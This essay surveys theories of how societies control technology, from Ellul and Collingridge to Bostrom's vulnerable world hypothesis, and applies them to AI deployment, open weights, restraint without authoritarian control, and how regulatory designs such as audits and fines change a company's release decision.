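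METR has already had such access. Its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026, and estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders without that access could not have measured this. But according to the blog, Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement about the estimate, and would have to do the same about a delay.

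With a copy of the standard Anthropic set for its next model, an evaluator could tell in January whether the company had met it or had stopped waiting without meeting it. The evaluator still cannot observe what Anthropic's managers would have done if waiting had cost ten times as much.

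## Theories of how societies control technology

An identifiable person made each of these decisions, usually a chief executive who set or postponed a launch date. Historians, sociologists and philosophers disagree about how much control such people really have. Who has a say over a useful technology matters a great deal if people can shape it, but hardly at all if it spreads whatever anyone wants.

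### Autonomous technology

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, made the most sweeping case that humans do not control technology in *The Technological Society* (1954). The book is about "technique", his term for every method, in any field, that people have worked out rationally and made as efficient as they can. Assembly lines, filing systems and advertising campaigns are all techniques.

Ellul argues that modern people no longer really choose between techniques. They compare two methods, measure the results and adopt the more efficient one. Anyone who prefers the other looks irrational and will eventually lose out to people who use the more efficient method. In one of his examples, surgeons learn to perform a previously impossible operation, and from then on nobody decides whether surgery should include it. Techniques also depend on each other. A mass-production factory needs transport,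 credit and advertising, so efficient methods spread into areas of life where nobody planned to introduce them.

If Ellul is right, nobody really decides on deployment, not even the technology's owners. He expected socialist planners to follow efficiency as strictly as capitalist managers would, so the governing criterion in his theory is efficiency, not profit.

The main weakness of the theory is that efficiency depends on the goal. A car designed to save fuel differs from one designed to save time or to protect pedestrians, and no measurement can show which of these goals to pursue. The theory is also more of a warning than a law of history, because Ellul wrote in his foreword to the American edition that his forecast would fail if enough people recognised the threat to their freedom and resolved to resist it.

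Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, accepts much of Ellul's description but explains it by ordinary causes. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) describes a "technological imperative", by which people who choose a machine must also provide everything it needs to work. Drivers need factories, repair shops, fuel and highways. A society that relies on electricity for its basic activities has to keep building power stations, and anyone who objects seems foolish or malicious. Winner compares having a technology to having a child, because the first decision commits people to many later ones they did not foresee.

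He also describes "technological drift", in which people adopt a technology for one purpose and then live with all its other results. They seldom plan to prevent side effects, partly because they hope for good ones they cannot yet imagine. He notes that children had watched television for almost thirty years before social scientists treated its effects on them as a serious question.

In Winner's account, people decide to deploy a technology, but they decide only on the first step. Engineers and officials then supply whatever the technology turns out to require. Winner calls this pattern a "voluntary determinism" because people could often have looked ahead. The growing noise of cities, for example, was easy to predict and could have been limited before it damaged anyone's health.

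People who believe technology is unstoppable have no reason to ask for a vote on it, so their belief can help to make it unstoppable. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars widely recognise an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society to fit. He argues that the belief itself has social causes. For instance, someone who lives in a suburb without buses or pavements experiences the car as a necessity, although planners could have built the suburb differently.

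### The bicycle and its riders

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied how people settle what a technology is for. Their paper *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984) uses the bicycle as its main example.

Pinch and Bijker use the term "interpretive flexibility" to mean that different groups understand the same object differently, and so see different problems for engineers to solve. They apply it to the bicycles of the 1870s, which had pedals fixed directly to a very large front wheel. A larger wheel carried the rider further with each turn of the pedals, but the rider sat high above it and could easily fly over the handlebars. Athletic young men liked the speed and the danger. Many women and older men considered the bicycle unsafe, and women in long skirts could hardly ride it.

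Manufacturers tried many bicycle designs before most settled on the low "safety bicycle", which had a chain and two wheels of similar size. The air-filled tyre helped to end the dispute over designs. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, which racing cyclists didn't regard as a problem, and some people found it ridiculous. When riders with air tyres began to win races, racers adopted the tyre as a solution to a different problem, how to go faster. Pinch and Bijker call the end of such a dispute "closure".

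Different groups wanted different things from a bicycle, so engineers could not have chosen a design on efficiency alone. The theory implies that deployment depends on which groups have enough money or standing to make others take their problems seriously.

Critics attack the theory on the same point. A researcher who studies the groups in a dispute can easily overlook people who never took part in it. Winner made this criticism in 1993 and called such people "missing actors". A study of the arguments between carmakers, drivers and road builders, for example, might leave out the families whose homes stood in the path of a motorway. The bicycle is also an easy case for the theory because little depended on its design, and no country's security was at stake.

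### Momentum in electric power

The American historian Thomas Hughes thought both sides were partly right, but about different stages in a technology's life. His *Networks of Power* (1983) compares the growth of electricity supply in the United States, Germany and Britain between 1880 and 1930. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarises his view that the result depended on social pressures as well as what the science made possible, and that the system to study includes banks and factories along with generators.

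The United States, Germany and Britain built different electricity systems from the same physics. Chicago and Berlin each had a dominant electricity company, while London had dozens of utilities supplying power at various voltages and frequencies. Politics explains much of the difference. A British law of 1882 let local authorities buy out a private electricity company after 21 years, which discouraged investors until Parliament doubled the period in 1888. According to *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an American Heritage interview with Hughes, worried councils in small towns stopped electrification for many years, and such episodes convinced him that people can control technology.

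Societies find it harder to control a technology as the system around it grows. *Momentum*, an introduction to Hughes's concept, describes how large systems absorb parts of their surroundings, as when companies buy their suppliers and try to control their workers' unions. Electricity companies also have a technical reason to expand, because customers in different places need power at different hours. Suppose three towns each need 100 megawatts at a different time of day and very little otherwise. Separately they need 300 megawatts of generators, but together they might manage with 150. Each new connection lowers costs and adds more people whose jobs, savings or daily routines depend on the network. Hughes called the resulting resistance to change "technological momentum".

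Inventors, investors and town councils all have real influence over deployment while a technological system is young. As the system matures, most of the influence shifts to the managers and engineers who run it, and they usually want to keep developing it in the same way.

Hughes later wrote that chance events, catastrophes and changes of conviction can redirect even a mature system, despite its momentum. American electricity companies had had local monopolies for decades when the oil crisis of the 1970s raised their costs. In 1978 Congress made them buy power from certain independent producers, which weakened their control over generation. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, adds the three later phases named in its title to Hughes's scheme.

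The concept is less useful for prediction. Hughes could show that a system had momentum by pointing to failed attempts to change it, but this is little help to a legislator who wants to know how many years remain before a system becomes hard to change.

### Selection by competition

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposes that societies with very different histories end up with similar technologies because military and economic competition acts on them like natural selection. A society may reject a powerful technology for any reason, but societies that adopt it become richer and stronger. They then conquer the others, outgrow them or persuade them to copy. Eventually, most of the surviving societies use the technology, even if few of them wanted it.

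Small advantages can have large effects if they last. If two economies start at the same size and grow by 1% and 2% a year, the second is 2.7 times as large as the first after a century.

Japan illustrates the mechanism. Its rulers largely closed the country and left its weapons out of date for two centuries, while no rival could punish them for it. American warships arrived in 1853 and forced Japan to open its ports. A new government then built railways, factories and a conscript army, and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia. Japanese leaders made all these decisions themselves, but after 1853 the alternative to modernizing was probably foreign domination.

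Dafoe argues that how determined the course of technology looks depends largely on the scale of observation, so he does not reject studies such as the one of the bicycle. A historian who follows one workshop for ten years sees arguments and accidents, while one who compares continents over five centuries sees nearly everyone acquire guns, steam engines and electricity.

Firms face a similar process, which can work faster because a firm can go bankrupt within a few years. As in the competition argument, managers decide on deployment, but those who reject competitive technologies gradually lose influence. Dafoe's theory concerns which actors remain after many contests, whereas the race model described earlier covers only one.

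The theory applies only when the technology gives a large advantage, rivals can exploit it, and the losers shrink, disappear or imitate the winners. These conditions do not always hold. Rivals can sometimes agree to remove the advantage, and customers and allies may prefer a careful partner, in which case competition rewards care.

Selection is also poor at weeding out technologies that cause rare disasters, because it favours whatever has worked so far. A technology that brings its users profits for fifty years and then kills them will spread until then. Even if Dafoe is right that competition determines which technologies spread, those technologies may not be good for the competitors.

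### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-author of the race model, conjectures in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. He calls this the "technological completion conjecture".

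He argues that research priorities affect the order of discoveries more than which ones are eventually made. Even if nobody funds an approach, general progress in instruments and understanding eventually makes it so easy that a tiny effort succeeds, or someone reaches the same capability by another route.

Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false even if research never stops. A physically possible capability might be too difficult for anyone ever to achieve, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed. A permanent and effective ban on one line of research would be an example of the second case, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail is assuming the conclusion.

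The conjecture also has no deadline. It would hold whether a capability arrived in 2030 or 2530, but most people who want to delay a technology would consider five extra centuries a success. It concerns only what people will be able to do. Bostrom states that obtaining a capability doesn't imply using it in any particular way, or at all, and that the results may depend on law, culture, individual choices and the order in which technologies arrive. The conjecture therefore doesn't settle who decides on deployment.

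### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British researcher David Collingridge described a problem of timing now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society could easily change it, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, change has become expensive and slow.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why knowledge of a technology's effects comes late. Early versions are still changing, and many of the effects appear only after people have turned the technology into products, used it on a large scale and arranged other activities around it. For example, a few cars on country roads in 1900 gave little sign of the smog and traffic jams that came later.

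A technology becomes hard to change as other things are built or changed to fit it, a condition that Collingridge calls entrenchment. Once cars are common, builders put houses far from shops and railway companies close lines. People who then want fewer cars have to change the houses and the railways too.

#### Cheap mistakes

Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper in assuming that people will always make mistakes, and he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He looked for ways to make mistakes less damaging and easier to correct. He called a decision "corrigible" if people can discover an error quickly and at little cost, the error does little damage in the meantime, and they can correct it quickly and cheaply.

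Genus and Stirling collect Collingridge's practical advice in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open so that they never depend on one, to proceed in small steps, and to keep looking for errors after a technology is established. If they do not know how much a correction would cost, he recommended choosing an option with low fixed costs, because they will lose less by abandoning it. His warning signs of an inflexible technology were long construction times, very large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, the American space shuttle, prefabricated tower blocks and large irrigation schemes.

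Flexible options usually cost more. Suppose a utility expects to need 1,000 megawatts of extra power. It would have to order a single large station now, for $2 billion. It could instead order ten small stations one at a time, for $250 million each, or $2.5 billion in all.

If the forecast is right, the large station saves $500 million. If demand grows by only 300 megawatts, three small stations would be enough and cost $750 million, so a utility that chose the large one would have overspent by $1.25 billion. The small stations are cheaper on average if the chance of this forecasting error is more than about 29%.

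Collingridge would have objected to the 29% figure. He thought that putting a probability on everything hides how little people know, and preferred to ask which choice would cost less if it turned out to be wrong. That is reasonable advice when nobody has a sound basis for an estimate. But a utility following it still wouldn't know how large a saving to give up for flexibility, and if the large station saves enough money, even a cautious utility should build it.

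#### What makes correction difficult

Forecasts can also seem to confirm themselves, in what Collingridge called the "hedging circle". Planners who fear an electricity shortage assume that demand will grow quickly, and they build large power stations. Electricity becomes plentiful, customers use more of it, and the forecast appears to have been right. The planners never learn whether a smaller system with better insulated houses would have served people as well.

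Competition also makes correction harder. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge had in mind rivalry between firms, countries and regional blocs. Rivals can become so committed to one vision of the future that they compete only to improve the same design. None of them explores alternatives, so society has nothing to switch to when the design turns out badly.

Collingridge also distrusted experts who depend on the organisations they advise. In the 1930s the leading authority on lead in the environment was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory received money from the lead industry. His findings led to an incorrect official limit for safe exposure. Collingridge wanted experts to argue openly for different sides, with enough funding on each side to make it a real argument, and did not think they had to be neutral.

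In practice, those who have already invested in a technology make the deployment decisions, together with the experts they employ. Collingridge wanted to divide this power among the affected groups and give each a veto.

#### Objections

Foresight is sometimes possible. Winner's example of city noise shows that people can ignore a problem they could easily have predicted, and then they can't truthfully say that nobody could have known. Bostrom adds that predictability is a matter of degree and that the distant future is not always harder to predict than the near future. It may be hard to predict where a traveller will be an hour into a journey but easy to predict that she will have reached her destination after five. He also argues that societies need prediction even to adapt, since they have to judge which lessons from the past still apply.

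Collingridge's advice survives this objection fairly well because it requires only general foresight. A government can know that a project that takes ten years to build will be expensive to reverse without knowing what will go wrong with it.

Societies have also changed entrenched technologies. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and by the 1970s cars and refineries across the United States were designed around it. The government still forced a gradual reduction and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. This shows that entrenched technologies can still be controlled. Collingridge claimed only that control becomes expensive and slow, and the lead case supports him, since Americans breathed the fumes for decades.

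Genus and Stirling raise the more serious problem that Collingridge doesn't explain how to identify the affected groups, bring them into the decision, or give them influence over more powerful groups. The vetoes he proposes could also protect a bad technology, since the industry that profits from it is an affected group. Small steps are also poorly suited to some problems. Genus and Stirling mention climate change, which may require large changes quickly.

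A policy of learning from mistakes also fails if a single mistake could be catastrophic. Collingridge's answer was to avoid decisions that people cannot take in small steps. That may mean giving up a technology with great benefits to prevent a disaster that would never have happened.

### Hosted access and open weights

The theories lead to different expectations about whether AI developers sell access to a model on their own servers or publish its weights.

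| Theory | What it leads one to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous technology (Ellul) | Developers use whichever method gets more work out of AI, whatever the public thinks | Developers permanently give up a clearly more efficient method |
| Social construction | Countries or industries settle on different methods, depending on which groups have influence | The same method wins everywhere, whoever has influence |
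| Momentum | Hosted access becomes harder to restrict as data centres, contracts and dependent products accumulate | Large, old services are as easy to restrict as small, new ones |
| Competitive selection | Leaders host their models to charge for them, and some followers publish weights to win users | Developers give up large advantages for years and keep their position |
| Completion conjecture | The same capabilities arrive eventually under either method | A possible capability never arrives, although research continues |
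| Collingridge dilemma | Mistakes are cheap to correct in a new hosted service, expensive in an old one, and mostly impossible to correct after publication | Developers reliably identify the harms before release |

Most real decisions fit several of these theories. OpenAI published the weights of some models in August 2025 while selling access to others. Competition for two kinds of customer would explain this, but so would different groups persuading OpenAI to serve different needs. A better test would come if developers in several countries acquired a dangerous but profitable capability at about the same time. If they all published the weights despite different laws and public attitudes, that would support Dafoe. If only some did, and the difference lasted for years without ruining the cautious developers, Pinch and Bijker would have the better explanation.

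Momentum and the Collingridge dilemma look similar but differ in how they apply to open weights. Hughes's theory of momentum explains why a developer hesitates to withdraw a hosted model once other organisations depend on it. But published weights can be impossible to recall on the first day, before anyone depends on them, so momentum cannot be the reason. Collingridge's theory covers both cases because he asks how difficult a correction would be, whatever the cause.

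His advice also doesn't clearly favour either hosted access or open weights. Hosted access relies on a few companies with enormous data centres, long construction times and heavy capital spending, which are the warning signs on his list. Open weights let users avoid depending on a single supplier and correct a model's faults themselves, but the developer can no longer prevent misuse.

A developer could reduce the conflict by hosting a model first and publishing its weights later, after learning how people use it. This would give society some knowledge of the effects while the model is still easy to control. The developer would still have to test separately what people could do with the weights after removing the safeguards.

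If the completion conjecture is right and everyone will eventually have the capability, withholding the weights only gains time, and the value of that time depends on what people do with it. Two extra years could be very useful to a hospital if it spends them repairing its software, but of little use otherwise.

### Is commercial dominance inevitable?

Ellul comes closest to arguing that safety inevitably loses when it conflicts with efficiency. But he expected efficiency to override owners' wishes too, so his theory doesn't imply that commercial interests prevail, and he allowed that people might resist. The completion conjecture sounds just as final, but it concerns what people will be able to do, and societies could still strictly limit the use of a capability that everyone could have.

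Dafoe argues that commercial criteria are likely to dominate when deployment brings a large advantage, firms that wait lose their influence, and nobody can change the rewards by law or agreement. The evidence that these conditions hold is much stronger for some markets than for others. Hughes argues that commercial criteria are likely to dominate in a mature system built by commercial companies, because by then customers, lenders and staff all have reasons to keep the system growing. He expects politics to have much more influence in a young system.

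In the theories of Winner and of Pinch and Bijker, the dominance of commercial criteria is a choice, though people often make it by default or exclude some of those it affects. Collingridge's theory also treats it as a choice, and implies that a society that wants a different criterion should impose it early, before there is proof of harm.

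## Whether restraint requires authoritarian control

A society that wants safety to govern AI deployment needs some way to stop developers who disagree. Some writers conclude that, for a very dangerous technology, only an authoritarian government could do this. Distinguishing authoritarian control from ordinary coercion makes their argument easier to judge.

### Coercion that people can contest

A measure is coercive if people face a penalty for ignoring it. A speeding fine is coercive, and so is the licence a company needs to run a nuclear power station. Neither is authoritarian as long as the people it binds can challenge it in court, criticise it openly and vote for politicians who promise to repeal it.

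| Measure | Coercive? | Can people contest it? |
|---|---|---|
| Court injunction against a release | Yes | Yes. Both sides argue before a judge, and the loser can appeal. |
| Licence to deploy | Yes | Yes. An applicant can appeal against a refusal, and the legislature can change the conditions. |
| Secret order to a developer | Yes | Partly. The developer may be able to appeal, but voters and journalists cannot object to an order they have never heard of. |
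| Universal surveillance | Yes | Perhaps at first. It gets harder once the government can watch anyone who organises against it. |
| Voluntary accord between companies | No | Yes. A company can refuse to sign, or leave. |

The drawback of contestable measures is that the government can lose. In 1979 the US Department of Energy obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The magazine appealed, and the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes the article's author, Howard Morland, who thought that secrecy allowed the nuclear establishment to "conduct business as usual". A secret order might have kept the information out of print for longer, but readers would also have had no chance to consider Morland's objection.

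### The pessimistic argument

The argument that restraint requires authoritarian control has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Restraint fails if one capable actor defects, meaning that it goes ahead while the others hold back.
2. Some capable actor always gains by defecting.
3. Only pervasive surveillance and force can stop every defector.
4. Therefore, mechanisms that people can contest will fail.

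The conclusion also needs an unstated assumption, that no society could keep such surveillance and force open to challenge.

The first two premises become more plausible as the number of capable actors grows. Suppose each actor has a 1% chance of defecting in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one defects that year is about 5% with five actors and more than 99.9% with 1,000. If the threat of punishment halves each actor's chance of defecting, the yearly risk falls to about 2.5% with five actors but stays above 99% with 1,000. Fines and lawsuits can therefore reduce the risk from a small industry far more than the risk from a large population. Even five actors need continued attention, because a 5% yearly risk adds up to about 40% over ten years.

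Bostrom gives the most careful version of the argument. He asks what would have happened if people had been able to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Almost everyone would want to prevent its use, but a few people would use it out of hatred or curiosity, or to extort others, and some of them would not care about being caught. If one person in a million were like this, the world would have about 8,000 of them.

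Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at stopping dangerous individuals and at settling conflicts between states. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world economic output of more than half lasting over a decade.

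Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what it might take to stop every individual. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI programs analyse the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious and can send police or a drone. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. A government might also have to build the system before it knew of a specific danger, because it might have only hours or days of warning. Bostrom accepts that this would create a means of "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could use for its own purposes. To reduce the risk, he suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before anyone can use the system, but he leaves open whether that would work.

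He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, or that surveillance would be worth its dangers if it were true. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

More importantly, Bostrom thinks surveillance is central to only one kind of danger, in which individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction. He treats three others differently:

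- When many people each do a little damage, as with greenhouse gases, governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape.
- When a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something dangerous, watching ordinary citizens helps little. It could even make matters worse, since states with tight control over their people have fought the bloodiest wars.
- When everyone involved wrongly believes a technology is safe, the main remedy is more caution by whoever uses it first, which works only if less careful users do not follow.

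Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in the second of these groups, where the remedy is an authority or agreement strong enough to bind the racers. He notes that, under his hypothesis, one dominant superpower could impose it on everyone else. People in every other country would then be under authoritarian control, because they could not vote the superpower's government out. A treaty with inspectors would also bind the racers, but its members could renegotiate it.

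He also recommends milder measures against the danger from individuals. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. This resembles hosting an AI model instead of publishing its weights. Licences and background checks could support both arrangements, and the people subject to them could still go to court.

### Jonas and Mumford

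The philosopher Hans Jonas worried more about majorities than about lone defectors. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that people must never gamble with humanity's existence, and that when forecasts conflict they should give priority to the bad one. He feared that rising consumption would slowly ruin the environment and that voters would not accept a lower standard of living for the sake of people not yet born. An autocratic government has an advantage here because it can impose unpopular measures without consent.

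*Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) examines Jonas's most notorious passages, in which he wrote of a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights" and considered whether leaders might have to deceive the public into accepting austerity. Dinneen interprets these remarks as a warning about the tyranny that an ecological crisis might make necessary, which Jonas hoped would frighten people into changing their behaviour while they still had a choice. Jonas also wrote that the solution should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", which fits this interpretation but still allows compulsion.

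Other readers take the remarks at face value. The political theorist Kerry Whiteside objected that Jonas compared real democracies with an idealised communist state. Dinneen replies that Jonas also discussed the failings of actual communist governments. *Hans Jonas' Vision of Responsible Politics for the Technological Civilization* (2021) concludes that Jonas's ethics is incompatible with liberal democracy, and that total technocratic government could destroy the human dignity he wanted to protect.

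Even if tyranny is sometimes the lesser evil, Jonas's argument depends on a tyranny that is both well-intentioned and well-informed. Dinneen asks whether such a government has ever existed. A tyrant's subjects also have no peaceful way to remove him if he turns out to be neither.

The American historian Lewis Mumford had noticed the same attachment to comfort but drawn the opposite lesson. *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (Mumford, 1964) divides technology into two traditions. Authoritarian technics consists of large, centrally directed systems, beginning with the workforce that built the pyramids. Democratic technics is small-scale production that a craftsman or farmer controls. In his view, modern people accept the authoritarian kind because it offers a "magnificent bribe" of food, transport, medicine and entertainment, provided they take whatever the system supplies.

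Jonas hoped that a powerful government might restrain technology, but Mumford thought that people who run large systems feel compelled to expand them. Among these people he included the "technical and managerial elite", who measure their own success by the system's growth. On his view, giving them more power would be unlikely to make them stop.

Mumford called authoritarian technics powerful but "inherently unstable", since the ancient systems fell apart when one link in the chain of command broke. But he also thought automation had removed their greatest weakness, their dependence on workers who might disobey, so his account gives little reason to expect modern ones to collapse. His alternative was local control, which would give the world thousands of potential defectors if a small workshop could make Bostrom's easy bomb.

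### Genetic engineering in 1974 and 2018

In July 1974, eleven American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying drug-resistance genes or genes from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory. Every research group had a motive to ignore the request, because the first to publish could win fame and perhaps a Nobel Prize.

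As far as anyone knows, no laboratory broke the pause. It lasted until February 1975, when scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. In 1977 a University of California team competing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the clones and started again with an approved carrier.

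Scientists soon had a profitable substitute, because they could do nearly the same experiments with weakened bacteria that barely survived outside a laboratory. They lost about seven months but kept the technology. The pause is good evidence that a few hundred specialists who know each other and depend on the same funders can restrain themselves briefly, but it is weak evidence about how companies with billions of dollars at stake would behave.

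In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had hoped to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Chinese guidelines had prohibited implanting such embryos, and scientists in many countries considered it irresponsible. But the guidelines had no serious penalties, and he expected fame. The parents had a safer option, since clinics can wash sperm to prevent a father from passing on the virus.

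China had one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems when He Jiankui broke the scientific norm against creating gene-edited babies there. According to the Chinese court that sentenced him to three years in prison, he and his colleagues had forged ethical review documents. Surveillance is of little use if officials are looking for political dissent and a violation looks like ordinary fertility treatment. China made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime in 2021.

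This case supports the second premise, because one scientist did expect to gain. It is less favourable to the first. His announcement damaged his career, and for years afterwards no other scientist announced such a birth. But the temptation remains, and by 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on editing embryos.

### The American supersonic airliner

Boeing spent the late 1960s developing an airliner that would fly faster than sound, with the US government paying most of the cost. Opponents objected to the expense, the noise and possible damage to the ozone layer. Congress stopped the funding in March 1971, with the Senate voting 51 to 46 against it.

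Boeing, its workers and some airlines had reasons to continue developing a supersonic airliner, but Boeing could not afford to do so alone. Foreign rivals openly went ahead, with Britain and France already testing Concorde and the Soviet Union developing the Tu-144. If the first premise were true, the American decision to stop should have failed.

Instead, the British and French lost money on Concorde. Only 14 of the planes entered regular airline service, all with the two countries' national carriers. The Boeing 747, which had begun flying passengers in 1970, was a profitable substitute that carried far more people at a much lower cost per seat. American politicians never had to choose between safety and keeping up with a successful foreign competitor, so the case is weak evidence about a technology that makes its first users rich. It does show that a rival's decision to go ahead with a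 technology doesn't prove the technology will be profitable.

### Ozone and lead

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were profitable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. After scientists found that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to limit production, and later to phase it out. Any manufacturer could gain by selling CFCs while its competitors stopped, and any country could protect its own industry while others repaired the ozone layer.

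The treaty reduced both temptations. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. DuPont, the largest producer, had long resisted regulation, but it could develop and sell substitutes. Every country eventually joined.

Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They detected it by measuring the air, without watching any individuals. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The ban still worked because a few years of cheating by some factories delayed the ozone layer's recovery but did not prevent it.

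The result depended partly on luck. Bostrom imagines that CFCs had been useful on a far greater scale and had caused severe, delayed climate change. Industry would then have resisted harder, and governments might have acted too late.

Restraint on leaded petrol failed without anyone secretly defecting. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey sold the lead additive through a joint company. After several workers died of lead poisoning in 1924, some American cities and states banned it and the company suspended sales. A government committee found no good grounds for prohibition, and sales resumed in 1926. Ethanol also prevented engine knock, so drivers could have used it instead, but it was a poor substitute for the companies because nobody could patent it.

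For decades, no rule barred manufacturers from selling leaded petrol. When American regulators acted in the 1970s, they were helped by a new commercial reason to remove lead, which ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to reduce other pollution. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021. Better surveillance would not have sped up the phase-out much, because companies sold the fuel openly at petrol stations.

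### How often people resist

Five cases are too few to show how often restraint works. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term development of AI, has collected examples of "resisted technological temptations", technologies that people had strong incentives to pursue but did not. Matthijs Maas (2022), an AI governance researcher, argues in *Paths Untaken* that restraint is more common than people assume. People underestimate it partly because abandoned technologies leave few traces.

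Lists like these can also mislead in the other direction, by including technologies that disappeared because they were expensive or disappointing, as the supersonic airliner was. Giving those up took little restraint. The best examples would be technologies that people held back from for decades even though the profits were large and well documented and there was no good substitute. None of the five cases above meets that standard.

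### Whether authoritarian states choose safety

The pessimistic argument also assumes that a government powerful enough to stop every defector would want to. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986 is a reason to doubt this. The Soviet state owned the reactor, had no competitors in the electricity market and could have imposed any safety rule.

Soviet planners wanted a lot of electricity quickly, and they chose a reactor type that their factories could build without the huge steel pressure vessels other designs needed. The design had no full containment building. Under some conditions, inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power instead of reducing it. Specialists had noticed this effect at another plant in 1983, but nobody properly warned the operators at Chernobyl. The day before the accident, the regional grid controller delayed a safety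 test for about nine hours because customers needed the electricity, so the test fell to the night shift.

Production targets influenced Soviet decisions about the Chernobyl plant much as revenue can influence a company's decisions. Secrecy then made mistakes harder to correct. The government announced the accident only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout, and it let the May Day parade in Kyiv go ahead. Soviet newspapers could not have exposed the fault in the control rods, nor could residents have sued to close the plant.

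Chernobyl undermines Jonas's hope for a well-informed tyranny, because officials who fear punishment have good reason to hide bad news from the people in charge. But one accident does not show that authoritarian states are generally less safe. In democratic Japan, the nuclear regulator was too close to the industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

### The weakest premise

The third premise, that only pervasive surveillance and force can stop defectors, is the weakest. Biologists kept to the 1974 pause without either, and the Montreal Protocol relied on trade restrictions, funding, substitutes and air sampling. He Jiankui defected under a government that had both. The second premise is also too strong, since a treaty or a better product can make defection unprofitable, though its defenders can reply that one person who still thinks it profitable is enough. Whether the first premise holds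 depends on the harm. One factory that makes CFCs does limited damage, while one person who releases an engineered virus could start a pandemic.

The third premise would hold if a technology were cheap and easy to hide, if a single use could cause a catastrophe, and if some people able to use it did not fear punishment. Training a frontier AI model currently takes too many chips to meet the first condition. Inspectors could check data centres and chip sales without watching the public, though doing so in a rival country would require an agreement. Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals made it easier for countries to agree to the Montreal Protocol, but it is unclear what would compensate a country for giving up a lead in AI.

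Cheaper training or published weights could change this. If anyone could download a model that made it easy to create a pandemic virus, the situation would be close to Bostrom's easy bomb scenario. A government could use licences and inspections to control a few companies before the weights were published, but afterwards it would have to watch everyone with a suitable computer, or control the laboratory equipment and DNA that an attacker would still need.

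## Regulation of deployment

A government can regulate the deployment decisions of a few AI companies without monitoring everyone else. It can require a company to disclose what it knows about a model, have an independent auditor examine the model, fine the company for breaking a rule, or forbid a release until an official approves it.

### How each design changes a release decision

In the worked example, a company gains $200 million by releasing a faulty model now, but the release has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The company's own expected loss is only $50 million, so it is $150 million better off releasing the model now than waiting.

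A disclosure rule makes the company publish the fault, but the company will delay deployment only if the reaction from customers, investors or staff would cost it more than $150 million. Customers have little reason to react to a fault that endangers only strangers, so disclosure is least effective against this kind of harm. Courts and legislators can still use the published evidence later.

An auditor can find faults that the company missed or played down. If an audit shows that the chance of disaster is 5% instead of 1%, the company's own expected loss rises to $250 million, and it delays the release without being forced to. If the audit confirms the 1% estimate, the company releases the model unless someone who reads the audit has the power to stop the release.

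A fine raises the cost of releasing the model. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion. If the company weighs that only against the $200 million gain, the fine deters it when the chance of being fined exceeds about 13%. If it also counts the $50 million it already expects to lose, the chance has to exceed only 10%.

Whether a fine deters the company depends on what triggers it. If the regulator acts only after a disaster, the chance of a fine is at most 1%, and the expected fine is at most $15 million. To deter the company, the fine would have to exceed $15 billion, or 30% of turnover. A much smaller fine would be enough if the regulator could impose it for releasing a model with a known fault, whether or not the model hurts anyone, but the regulator would then need inspectors who catch at least one such release in ten.

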